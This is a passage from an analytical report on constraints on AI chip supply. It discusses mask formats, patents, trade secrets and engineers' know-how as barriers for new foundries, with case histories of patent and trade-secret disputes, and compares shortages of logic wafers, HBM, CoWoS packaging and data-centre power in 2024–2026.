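The date for larger masks could easily slip. Progler says that nearly every machine in a mask shop would have to be redesigned or replaced, and the suppliers of blanks would have to make larger plates with equally few defects. *International Conference on EUVL 2025 Conference Report* (Itani, 2025) lists mask infrastructure, including the choice between stitching and larger masks, as the second-ranked development concern at the conference. A delay would postpone the gain in productivity, but it would not stop TSMC from making large accelerators, since TSMC could keep using low-NA machines, smaller dies or stitching.

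Larger masks could also make it harder for smaller chipmakers to stay at the leading edge. The low-NA and high-NA machines in ASML's next generation will share a common design, and Russell expects both to take the larger mask if the industry adopts it. Both would then print more wafers an hour. But a chipmaker that wanted only low-NA machines would still have to equip its mask shop for the new format, and if it could not afford to, it might be unable to use ASML's newest machines.

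## Patents, trade secrets and know-how as barriers to entry

A company with enough money could order EUV machines and a mask set, but it would still have to learn how to use them and license methods that other firms have patented. TSMC alone held more than 37,000 patents worldwide in 2019 (TSMC, 2019).

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. TSMC's patents don't limit its own output, so they reduce the world's supply of chips only if they stop another manufacturer, raise its costs or discourage it from starting.

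### How a patent could reduce the number of chips

A patent owner who wins in court can ask for an injunction, an order to stop making or selling the infringing product. In the United States, the owner can also go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can ban infringing imports. Most AI accelerators sold in the country are imported, so a ban could close the largest market to infringing chips. Their makers could still sell them elsewhere.

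US courts grant patent injunctions less readily than they once did. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that a judge must first consider whether money would be adequate compensation, and patent owners that make no products now rarely get an injunction. The International Trade Commission (ITC) does not have to apply that test, but it must consider the public interest, and the president can veto its import bans within 60 days. In 2013, the Obama administration vetoed a ban on older iPhones and iPads in a case over a Samsung patent. A ban on Nvidia's GPUs would be an obvious candidate for another veto.

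Patent owners more often want royalties. *Patent Litigation in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Ziedonis, 2003) reports that IBM used to charge 1% of the sales of products that used its patents and raised this to between 1% and 5% around 1987. A 5% royalty on a $30,000 wafer would be $1,500. At 47 usable dies per wafer, that would add about $64 to the cost of a two-die Rubin GPU, or less than 0.2% of a $35,000 price. This would give TSMC no reason to make fewer wafers.

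Patents are a greater obstacle for a newcomer, because it has to pay for licences before it earns any profit. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) quotes an industry executive's 1998 estimate that a new manufacturer would spend $100–200 million on licences for basic manufacturing methods and get no useful technology in return. A new fab cost a little over $1 billion at the time, so licences could add 10 to 20% to the cost of entry.

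### Why cross-licences help established firms

Established chipmakers avoid much of this cost through cross-licences, in which two firms let each other use their patents and one may pay the difference in value. Grindley and Teece (2003), in *Managing Intellectual Capital*, describe how Texas Instruments works out the payment from "proud lists", for which each side picks its best patents. Other negotiators count patents, because a single patent is hard to value. Hall and Ziedonis point out that counting patents gives firms a reason to patent even minor inventions.

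Suppose two chipmakers with equally good patents sell $10 billion and $6 billion of chips a year, and each would charge the other 1% of sales for a licence. The larger firm owes $100 million and the smaller owes $60 million, so the larger pays the difference of $40 million, or 0.4% of its sales. A newcomer with sales of $1 billion owes each of them $10 million and has no patents to license in return. If it needs licences from five such firms, it pays 5% of its sales.

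Some owners may refuse to license their technology. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) heard in interviews for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* that firms were reluctant to sell their technology and would trade it only with companies that had valuable patents of their own. They warn that established firms could together keep newcomers out this way, but they had no data on whether this had ever happened.

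Newcomers that only design chips may not have to negotiate over manufacturing patents, because a foundry's cross-licences can cover the chips it makes for customers unless the agreement forbids this. Ziedonis adds that some foundries, such as IBM at the time, charged more for wafers in return for protecting customers from patent claims.

Cross-licences are less useful against a patent owner that makes nothing. A chipmaker can answer a rival's lawsuit with one of its own, but a university or licensing company has no products to sue over.

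### Why chip companies patent so much

How highly chip companies rate patents is evidence of how well patents keep competitors away. In 1994 Cohen and colleagues ran the Carnegie Mellon survey, in which managers of 1,478 US industrial research labs estimated the share of their firms' recent innovations that each method of protection had protected effectively.

| Method | Chip products | Chip-making processes | Drugs |
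|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Lead time (being first) | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Manufacturing ability | 48% | 43% | 49% |
| Sales and service | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Patents | 27% | 23% | 50% |

The drug column is for new products. Only 18 of the labs worked on semiconductors, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between secrecy and patents is wide. In a 1983 survey, patents also ranked among the least effective methods in the chip industry. Neither result rules out a few very valuable patents, because the 1994 survey counted innovations without weighting them by value.

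Chip companies were nevertheless patenting more than ever. Between 1982 and 1992, their patents per million dollars of research spending doubled from about 0.3 to 0.6. To find out why, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at four manufacturers and three design firms in 1998, and analysed the patents of 95 US chip companies from 1979 to 1995.

The managers said the law had changed. Congress had created a specialised appeals court in 1982, and the court favoured patent owners. Losing a patent case to Polaroid then cost Kodak almost $1 billion and forced it to stop making instant cameras. At about the same time, Texas Instruments successfully sued Asian chipmakers and began to charge higher royalties. It earned almost $2 billion from its chip patents between 1986 and 1993, according to Grindley and Teece, cited by Ziedonis.

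Before the Kodak case, chipmakers generally expected infringing a patent to cost them at worst a late royalty payment. Afterward, they feared an order that would shut down a fab. One manager said that losing a week's production could cost millions of dollars. At the 2 nm fab that IBS priced, which could sell $18 billion of wafers a year, a lost week would cost about $350 million in sales.

Manufacturers responded by patenting inventions they had previously not bothered to patent, so that they had patents to trade. One company had 30 patents in 1990 and later filed more than 300 applications in a single year.

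The statistical results support this account. Hall and Ziedonis modelled the number of patents a firm applies for in a year as

expected patents = exp(β₁ log R + β₂ log K + other terms),

where R is research spending per employee and K is the value of plant and equipment per employee. The other terms include the firm's size and the year. Each β gives approximately the percentage change in patents when R or K rises by 1%. For 34 firms with data before, during and after the legal change, the estimates were:

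| | 1979–1983 | 1984–1988 | 1989–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ (research spending) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| β₂ (plant and equipment) | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

In the first period, firms with expensive factories did not patent more than others of the same size and research budget. By the last period, a firm with twice as much plant and equipment per employee applied for about 49% more patents (2^0.57 ≈ 1.49), while research spending had almost no relationship to the number of applications. We would expect this pattern if manufacturers were collecting patents to protect their fabs from injunctions.

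The sample is small and leaves out IBM, Motorola and all foreign firms, including Samsung. The managers also described their fear of injunctions eight years before the Supreme Court made injunctions harder to get, so the threat to a fab is probably smaller today, at least from patent owners that do not make chips themselves.

Stronger patents seem to have helped new firms that specialised in chip design. Few such firms entered the industry before 1986, but many did afterwards. Design firms founded after 1982 applied for almost five times as many patents as otherwise similar firms. Their managers said that patents helped them raise money from investors and protect a niche product against direct rivals. US law also protects a chip's layout, as it appears on the masks, from copying, but design firms put most of their effort into patents.

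Hall and Ziedonis acknowledge that more standardised manufacturing processes and the arrival of foundry services also contributed to this wave of design firms. Still, when the interviewers asked what would happen if the United States abolished its patent system, managers at both kinds of company worried about new design firms.

Ziedonis followed 136 US chip companies from 1973 to mid-2001 and found that design firms had more than twice the patent litigation rate of manufacturers and usually sued other design firms. Of the 136 companies, 56% were involved in at least one patent case. Relative to research spending, the number of cases was up to 93% higher in 1986–2000 than in the decade before. A lawsuit between design firms can take a product off the market, but a foundry with many customers can fill its fab with other chips.

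Most patent disputes never reach a court. British patent managers estimated in a 1994 survey that they settled 87% of their disputes without a lawsuit, and Japanese managers estimated around 80%. Court records therefore miss the companies that paid quietly or never entered the business, though they are good evidence of whether factories had to stop.

### Lawsuits between manufacturers

A dispute between GlobalFoundries and TSMC in 2019 could have stopped most of the world's leading-edge chips from entering the United States. GlobalFoundries had given up developing its 7 nm process a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries fires off barrage of patent lawsuits at Apple chip supplier TSMC* (2019) reports that it filed 25 lawsuits in the United States and Germany on 26 August. GlobalFoundries (2019) accused TSMC of infringing 16 patents and asked for import bans in both countries. It also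 had to name some of TSMC's customers, because they imported the chips. Reuters' *TSMC, GlobalFoundries settle patent disputes* (2019) lists Nvidia, Apple, Google and Qualcomm among those affected.

Five weeks later TSMC sued GlobalFoundries over 25 patents of its own. It said GlobalFoundries infringed them at five nodes, from 40 nm to 12 nm, and asked courts to stop the company from making and selling chips that used them. Each side could now threaten the other's factories, and at the end of October they dropped all their lawsuits. The settlement, which TSMC (2019) announced, lets each company use the other's existing patents, and any filed over the following ten years, until they expire.

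The dispute lasted nine weeks. No ban took effect, and none could have in that time, because an ITC case usually takes well over a year. TSMC's revenue rose by about 10% from the third quarter of 2019 to the fourth.

Nikon's dispute with ASML and Zeiss was about the machines that print chips. ASML (2004) announced a first settlement and cross-licence between the three companies. Nikon sued again in 2017, and JUVE Patent's *Nikon and ASML settle in immersion lithography battle* calls the resulting litigation one of the largest patent disputes in Europe. The companies agreed on terms in January 2019 and signed the final settlement in February, according to Nikon (2019).

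ASML and Zeiss paid Nikon €150 million, and Nikon says it and ASML would also pay each other 0.8% of their sales of immersion machines for ten years. ASML sells far more of these machines, so most of the royalties go to Nikon. The royalty on an €80 million machine is €640,000, too little to affect how many ASML builds.

TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, when SMIC was three years old, accusing it of infringing patents and stealing trade secrets. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using TSMC's secrets, and a California jury found in TSMC's favor in 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay TSMC $200 million and give it shares in SMIC, and SMIC's founder resigned as chief executive. In return, TSMC cancelled the roughly $40 million that SMIC still owed from the first settlement.

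No court closed SMIC's fabs, and the company was making 14 nm chips ten years later. But it lost about $335 million in cash and its leader while it was still trying to catch up, which may well have slowed it down. The second case, which did the most damage, was about trade secrets and a broken contract, so the dispute is weaker evidence about patents than its size suggests.

### Patents owned by universities and laboratories

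The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) could not be countersued in the way GlobalFoundries was. Its licensing arm owned an early patent on the FinFET. Intel had paid to license the patent, according to The Elec. In November 2016 the arm sued Samsung, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries in Texas. A jury found in 2018 that all three had infringed the patent and told Samsung to pay $400 million, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung Told to Pay $400 Million in FinFet Patent Dispute* (2018). The other two did not have to pay damages.

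The judge later cut the award to $203 million as a condition of denying Samsung a new trial, and the two sides settled, according to Law360's *KAIST, Samsung Settle $203M Patent Suit Over Firm's Protest*. Even the original $400 million is only 1.4% of the price of a $28 billion fab. Samsung kept making FinFET chips throughout the case.

Patents from US government laboratories probably influenced the industry more. In 1997, Intel and other chipmakers set up a consortium that paid three national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, to develop EUV lithography. ASML gained access to the results, but Nikon did not, because of American worries about giving the technology to a Japanese competitor. In 2001, ASML also bought Silicon Valley Group, an American licensee.

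These licensing decisions may be one reason the world has a single supplier of EUV machines. They were not decisive by themselves, since Nikon worked on EUV with Japanese partners and built test machines before it gave up. Patents from the consortium's main years, 1997 to about 2002, expired between about 2017 and 2022. EUV entered volume production in 2019, so the earliest patents had expired before the machines were in wide use. ASML and Zeiss have filed many newer patents, but they also have two decades of practice that nobody else has.

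### Disputes over HBM, bonding and gate-all-around transistors

Recent patent suits involve the memory and packaging used in AI chips. Netlist, an American memory company, sued Samsung and Micron in May 2025 over a patent that it says covers HBM. Later that year it asked the ITC to ban imports of some Samsung memory. A ban on HBM would matter more than most import bans, because very few firms make it and accelerators cannot ship without it. In November 2025 the licensing company Adeia sued AMD over patents that include hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips directly through their copper contacts. Neither Netlist nor Adeia had stopped any sales by the end of 2025.

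Korean media reported in February 2025 that Samsung had agreed to license bonding patents from YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, for its next generation of flash chips. YMTC was founded only in 2016 but had patented the technique early. If the report is right, Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, found it easier to pay YMTC than to design around its patents. Such a licence raises output, since Samsung could otherwise have faced a delay or a lawsuit.

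Gate-all-around transistors will probably lead to more patent lawsuits. FinFETs entered production around 2011, and KAIST's arm sued five years later. Samsung began making gate-all-around chips in 2022 and TSMC in 2025, so a similar delay would put the main lawsuits between 2027 and 2030. Fish & Richardson expect disputes over how much of a chip's value comes from a single invention, and over patents that are easier to challenge because they claim a whole transistor design without explaining how to manufacture it. Such disputes take years to settle and usually end in a payment.

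### Trade secrets and the 2 nm case

A patent applicant must disclose the method, and the application normally becomes public after 18 months. A company that wants exclusive use of a method beyond a patent's 20-year term, or doubts that it could detect copying inside a competitor's fab, may prefer to keep the method secret. The managers in the 1994 survey also preferred secrecy to patents. Chipmakers have many details they can keep secret, such as gas flows, temperatures, cleaning recipes and the causes of past defects.

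| | Who can learn it | How long it lasts | Where the owner can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Anyone can read it | Usually 20 years from filing | Only where a patent office granted it |
| Trade secret | Only people the owner trusts | As long as it stays secret | Where the law protects secrets |
| Tacit skill | People who have done the work | As long as they keep practising | No ownership, though contracts can restrict a job move |

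The law protects a trade secret only against theft or a breach of trust, so a competitor that develops the same method on its own may use it.

Taiwan treats TSMC's secrets as a matter of national security. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing information about the 2 nm process. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chip-making machines. Prosecutors say he asked former colleagues for data to help his new employer's etching machines qualify for 2 nm production. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

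The alleged recipient was a supplier that wanted to sell TSMC more machines, so the theft would not have directly created a rival foundry. But TSMC had good reason to worry, because equipment makers work with all its competitors and could pass information to them. The case did not delay volume production of TSMC's 2 nm chips, which began in late 2025.

TSMC's dispute with Wei-Jen Lo relates more closely to market entry. Lo, a senior vice-president at TSMC, retired in July 2025 and then joined Intel. TSMC sued him in November, saying he was likely to use or disclose its trade secrets. Intel denied having received any. Courts cannot easily separate a trade secret from what an experienced manager knows, such as which approaches have already failed.

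One trade-secret dispute ended with a factory nearly idle. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese start-up, planned to make 60,000 DRAM wafers a month with technology from UMC. Micron accused UMC of getting that technology from former Micron employees. UMC and Jinhua responded with patent suits in China, where a court temporarily banned 26 Micron products in July 2018. Micron expected the ban to reduce its revenue that quarter by about 1%.

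Jinhua suffered far more in October, when the US government banned exports of American equipment to it, years before any court had decided whether it had done anything wrong. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

### Skills that engineers learn on the job

Engineers often cannot write down everything that makes a process work. Skill that people have but cannot fully explain is called tacit knowledge. Intel used to have new fabs copy an existing one in every detail, down to the length of pipes, because it could not be sure which details affected yield.

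Know-how can be a barrier even when a company expands its own production. TSMC owned all the patents and trade secrets it needed for its first fab in Arizona, and had already run the process in Taiwan for years. In July 2023 it still postponed production from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people with the experience to install the equipment. It flew in technicians from Taiwan to train the local workers.

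Some of this knowledge moves when people change jobs. Liang Mong-song, a former senior director of research and development at TSMC, joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung was already making 14 nm FinFET chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable process. He moved to SMIC in 2017, and SMIC started 14 nm production two years later. Both companies already had thousands of engineers, so he cannot have done all this alone, but the lawsuit suggests TSMC thought his knowledge would help a competitor.

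A company can also buy the know-how together with the patents. GlobalFoundries gave up its own 14 nm process in 2014 and licensed Samsung's. Samsung supplied the recipes and sent engineers, and GlobalFoundries was in production about two years later. It already had fabs and a trained workforce, which a new company would not have.

### Would another leading-edge foundry appear without patents?

Patents may matter more than the lawsuits suggest. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a single ban won in a patent case could do more harm than it would in an industry with twenty manufacturers. A newcomer would have to deal with tens of thousands of patents, whose owners could demand high royalties or refuse to trade licenses. Investors know this, and a project they turned down for this reason would not appear in court records. The settlements among large firms may even be a sign that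 the patent system favors them at everyone else's expense.

There is also some historical evidence that patents can limit entry. In 1956 AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents widely. Ziedonis writes that this helped the early American chip industry to grow. But AT&T had also held a symposium in 1952 to teach licensees how to make transistors, and a small company could afford a factory at the time. Even in the early 1980s, a modern fab cost only about $100 million.

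In more recent examples, though, access to patents has not been enough to bring a company into the market. GlobalFoundries has been free to use the patents of TSMC, the market leader, since 2019, including those on TSMC's newest processes. It had also already installed EUV machines, but it has not returned to 7 nm. This is not a clean test, because GlobalFoundries had decided to leave for financial reasons before it got the licence. Nikon's 2004 cross-licence with ASML did not make it a supplier of production EUV machines either.

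Rapidus has a licence for IBM's 2 nm technology and sent engineers to work with IBM in New York, but it was still struggling to make working memory cells in the autumn of 2026. IBM had developed the process in a research facility and does not make chips in volume, so it could not teach Rapidus how to reach a high yield.

The costs point in the same direction. Suppose a newcomer runs the $28 billion fab at half capacity, sells each wafer for $30,000 and pays 5% of its sales in royalties. The royalties come to

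300,000 × $30,000 × 5% = $450 million a year,

compared with $5.6 billion for depreciation. Abolishing patents would help this company about as much as an 8% discount on the fab. Halving a high defect density would help it far more, because that can double its output of large dies.

The royalty rate is a guess, and a refusal to license would hurt a newcomer more than any plausible rate. But even with every patent for free, a newcomer would need the money for a fab, customers willing to wait, and several years of practice. Without patents, Samsung and Intel would still have low yields, and TSMC would keep its recipes secret.

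Ending patents would therefore probably not produce another leading-edge foundry within a decade. It might well reduce the number of new design firms, which rely on patents to raise money and to stop larger competitors from copying their products. A more promising way to create a foundry is to transfer a complete process and the engineers who run it, as Samsung did for GlobalFoundries. Terafab is trying something similar with Intel's 14A, but companies that know how to run a leading-edge process have little reason to teach it to a competitor.

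## Packaging, memory and power compared with wafer supply

A leading-edge manufacturing process produces only bare dies. The dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging capacity and a data centre with enough electricity before they can work as accelerators. The scarcest of these inputs limits the number of working accelerators, and which input is scarcest has changed several times since 2024.

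For the manufacturing inputs, the rule is

accelerators = min(W / w, M / m, P / p)

where W, M and P are the available logic wafers, memory and packaging capacity, and w, m and p are the amounts that one accelerator needs. Suppose a designer has enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, packaging for 90,000 and memory for 80,000. It can build 80,000. If memory makers then raise their output by 25%, there is memory for 100,000, but packaging stops the designer at 90,000, so output rises by only 12.5%. Extra wafers would have added nothing in either case.

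Packaging yield also affects how many dies and how much HBM a designer needs. When a package fails, the designer loses the dies and HBM inside it, so at a packaging yield of 95% it needs about 5% more of both for every accelerator it sells.

### Packaging in 2024, then HBM in 2025

The first serious shortage was of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025.

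TSMC was already expanding its CoWoS capacity, which rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers' share fell to 83–86%.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers used about 64% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024, 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025. US export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers, which left more for American ones, but new accelerators needed far more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, up from 141 GB in the H200. The global HBM market roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, while Nvidia's consumption nearly tripled.

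The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase:

| Input | Share used, 2024 | Share used, 2025 | Cost, 2024 | Cost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 66% | 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | – | 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 7% | 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
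| Other parts | – | – | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

### How reliable these estimates are

No company publishes these shares. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and chip specifications. Epoch starts with the number of accelerators each company sold and adds chips made but not yet sold. It then works out how many wafers, packages and gigabytes of HBM those chips needed, and assigns each input to the quarter when the manufacturer used it.

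Epoch estimates the supply of each input differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from a node by an estimated wafer price. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so at $20,000 each it sold about 400,000. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives a world total of 445,000. For HBM, Epoch divides one supplier's revenue by its estimated market share. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity.

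Other analysts' estimates are similar to Epoch's. SemiAnalysis' estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025 are a little lower in every quarter, and TrendForce estimates Nvidia's share of the year's HBM by value at 68%, compared with Epoch's 69%. The largest disagreement is over Google's chips, for which JP Morgan estimates 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and Epoch estimates 81,000. This is perhaps because JP Morgan counts everything ordered through Broadcom, which also works for other companies.

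One Epoch AI analysis put the four designers' share of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 at over 90%, but a later Epoch announcement gives 80–85%. The lower figure covers only the months from April 2025, after TSMC's expansion. The higher figure compares the year's chips with the packaging capacity of eight weeks earlier, roughly from November 2024 to November 2025. That period includes the end of 2024, when capacity was very tight, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when it was largest.

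For calendar year 2025, the newer method gives 87%. Applying its quarterly shares to the older window gives about 89%. Epoch changed its treatment of unsold stock between the two versions, which probably explains the small remaining gap.

Timing also explains most of the difference for logic wafers. The older analysis estimates the designers' share at about 12% of 3.2–3.5 million wafers, and the newer one estimates it at 10% of about 3.8 million. The announcement puts the share at about 11% for both 2024 and 2025, although the detailed method gives only 7% for 2024.

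### Why a small share made logic easier to get

AI companies could have obtained more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, because phones, PCs and network equipment used most of them. AI companies used 11% of the wafers, so they could have doubled their supply by taking about an eighth of everyone else's. They already used 97% of HBM, so buying every remaining stack would have increased their supply by only 3%.

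The four designers could also afford to outbid other buyers for logic wafers. These wafers made up 13% of their component costs in 2025, so paying 50% more for them would have raised total component costs by less than 7%. A phone maker has lower margins and would find it much harder to match that price.

TSMC's leading-edge fabs were busy, and contracts and product plans limit how quickly it can move capacity from one customer to another. But an AI company with enough money could still get more wafers without waiting for a new fab.

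### The move to 3 nm in 2026

That advantage shrank in 2026, when most major accelerator designers moved to the same node. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's MI400 are joining Rubin and Google's TPUs on TSMC's 3 nm processes.

In a model published in March, SemiAnalysis projects that AI accelerators, and the processors and network chips that work with them, will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch's 10–12%, which covers accelerators alone and includes the whole 5 nm family. The projected rise would leave AI companies less room to gain wafers by outbidding other customers. Taking all the remaining wafers would increase their supply by two-thirds if they started with 60%, but by only about 16% if they started with 86%.

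Some of the shift is voluntary, because phone makers had already planned to move their best processors to 2 nm. TSMC expects annual capacity for its 2 nm family to more than double in 2027, according to 张, so there should be room for these processors. Chiam and colleagues think that the 3 nm shortage is speeding up the move and that products that stay at 3 nm will not get all the wafers they need.

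TSMC cannot quickly add 3 nm lines because it has run out of clean-room space. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3 nm fabs above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some process steps to other fabs. Converting 5 nm equipment also yields more 3 nm wafers, but some of them replace wafers for other accelerators. The same equipment makes Nvidia's Blackwell, which SemiAnalysis expected to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026.

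Packaging was no longer the main problem by then. Analysts expect TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to be 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. TSMC has little reason to build more packaging lines than its logic wafers can fill. Customers also have alternatives. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some H200s, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's competing process to different degrees.

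A shortage could return, though, because packages are getting larger. TSMC already makes packages with five times the area of the reticle limit and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that limit. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size, or five of the largest planned size. TSMC can therefore process more wafers per month and still produce fewer packages. In October, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that the company would ensure sufficient capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

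### How many accelerators the phone industry could free up

Phone makers had planned to use about 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if TSMC gave some of them to AI companies:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra Google TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

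The second row implies only 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, but a wafer with 47 usable dies would be enough for about 23. SemiAnalysis must be assuming much lower yields or counting the other chips that each GPU needs.

That would also explain why Patel's estimate of wafers per gigawatt seemed high. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, his 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 Rubins, so one gigawatt would provide about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. That is plausible, since Nvidia's previous generation already needs about 2 kilowatts per GPU for the server rack alone. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently confirm each other, but their agreement makes his wafer count seem more plausible.

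The extra 0.7 million Rubin GPUs would need about 200 million GB of HBM. SemiAnalysis' figures imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB in 2026, so this would add almost 5% to demand that suppliers already cannot meet. The GPUs would also need space on packaging lines that TSMC sized for its existing supply of 3 nm wafers.

In March, memory was so expensive that it was pushing up the price of phones. Phone companies were still ordering enough chips for sales to grow slightly, but SemiAnalysis saw signs of a drop of more than 10%. By the autumn, laptops and game consoles cost more too, and Intel blamed a weak PC market for part of its poor sales forecast, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*.

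TSMC's results do not yet show that lower phone chip production has freed much capacity. Its revenue from smartphone chips rose 10% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 22%. Phone companies usually buy more chips in the autumn, though, and higher wafer prices may hide a fall in volume. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that component prices were hurting consumer markets and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027, so a larger shift from phones to AI may still come.

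### Why HBM takes three times as much wafer area

HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could rise to nearly four with the new HBM4. This is mainly because an HBM die stores fewer bits per square millimetre and more of the dies end up as waste.

An ordinary memory chip sends its data through a small number of connections at the edge of a module. An HBM stack has a thousand or more, and HBM4 doubles the number to 2,048. Part of each die stores no data because it holds the vertical wires that pass through the die, a margin around them, and extra circuits for reading many parts of the memory at once. The margin is needed because drilling holes in silicon disturbs nearby transistors.

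Stacking adds further losses. The manufacturer thins the dies and bonds 8, 12 or more on top of one another, and a bad layer or bond can ruin the stack. Suppose an HBM die takes twice the area per bit, 15% more of the dies fail before stacking than for ordinary DRAM, and each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of ending up properly bonded. The wafer area per working bit, relative to ordinary DRAM, is then

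2 / (0.85 × 0.98¹²) ≈ 3.0.

These inputs are only illustrative, because memory makers do not publish a breakdown. Requiring higher speeds increases the losses. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to carry about 11 gigabits a second on each connection, and in early 2026 the manufacturers had trouble making enough stacks that ran at that speed.

HBM therefore affects the rest of the memory market much more than its share of bits suggests. SemiAnalysis' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026. Because each bit of HBM takes three times the area of a bit of other DRAM, it uses about 22% of the wafers.

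The same ratio reduces what AI companies would gain from a fall in consumer demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that 25% fewer phones, PCs and other devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But if memory makers used the freed wafers for HBM, they would get only a third as many bits, or about 27% of HBM demand. That would still be several times what the extra Rubin GPUs need.

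SemiAnalysis expected consumer shipments to fall less, by 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for the drop. Servers also need more ordinary DRAM, so server makers would compete for whatever consumers did not buy.

### Memory contracts that run to the end of the decade

Memory makers had less reason to switch wafers to HBM in 2026 than in earlier years. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but ordinary DRAM became so scarce that its margins matched or even exceeded those on HBM, which customers had bought at agreed contract prices. AI companies that want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it.

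SK hynix, a leading HBM supplier, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026). In October it called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) shows that this claim covers both signed contracts and sales still under negotiation. The signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover somewhat more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Even so, the average price of its DRAM rose more than 25% in a single quarter, which is hard to explain without a real shortage.

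The memory maker Micron has already signed contracts for more than 75% of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

Customers are asking SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that some have responded by planning for stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. Each accelerator then uses less memory, which lowers m in the formula. Rubin has 288 GB in eight stacks of 12 layers. With 8 layers of the same dies, it would have 192 GB, and the same supply of memory dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. Shorter stacks also fail less often.

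Each GPU would be less useful for large AI models, but the change may still be worthwhile for a company with unused logic dies. SK Hynix expects higher-capacity dies in the next generation to make up for much of the loss. Designers can therefore partly relieve a shortage by changing the chip, even when their suppliers cannot produce more.

New production will help only gradually. SK Hynix expects its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and plans to spend much more on expansion in 2027. But it will open the clean rooms of later fabs in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Some customers have offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines.

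### Whether chips or electricity run out first

A shortage of electricity can stop owners from using their accelerators, even though it does not stop TSMC from making them. In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was keeping some Nvidia server racks in warehouses because certain data centres lacked the power to run them. According to *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026), Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks in August and around $3 billion every month afterwards.

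IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that this does not mean all the racks are idle. Amazon called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will be installed. A company that waited until every building was ready might also lose its place in the queue for chips.

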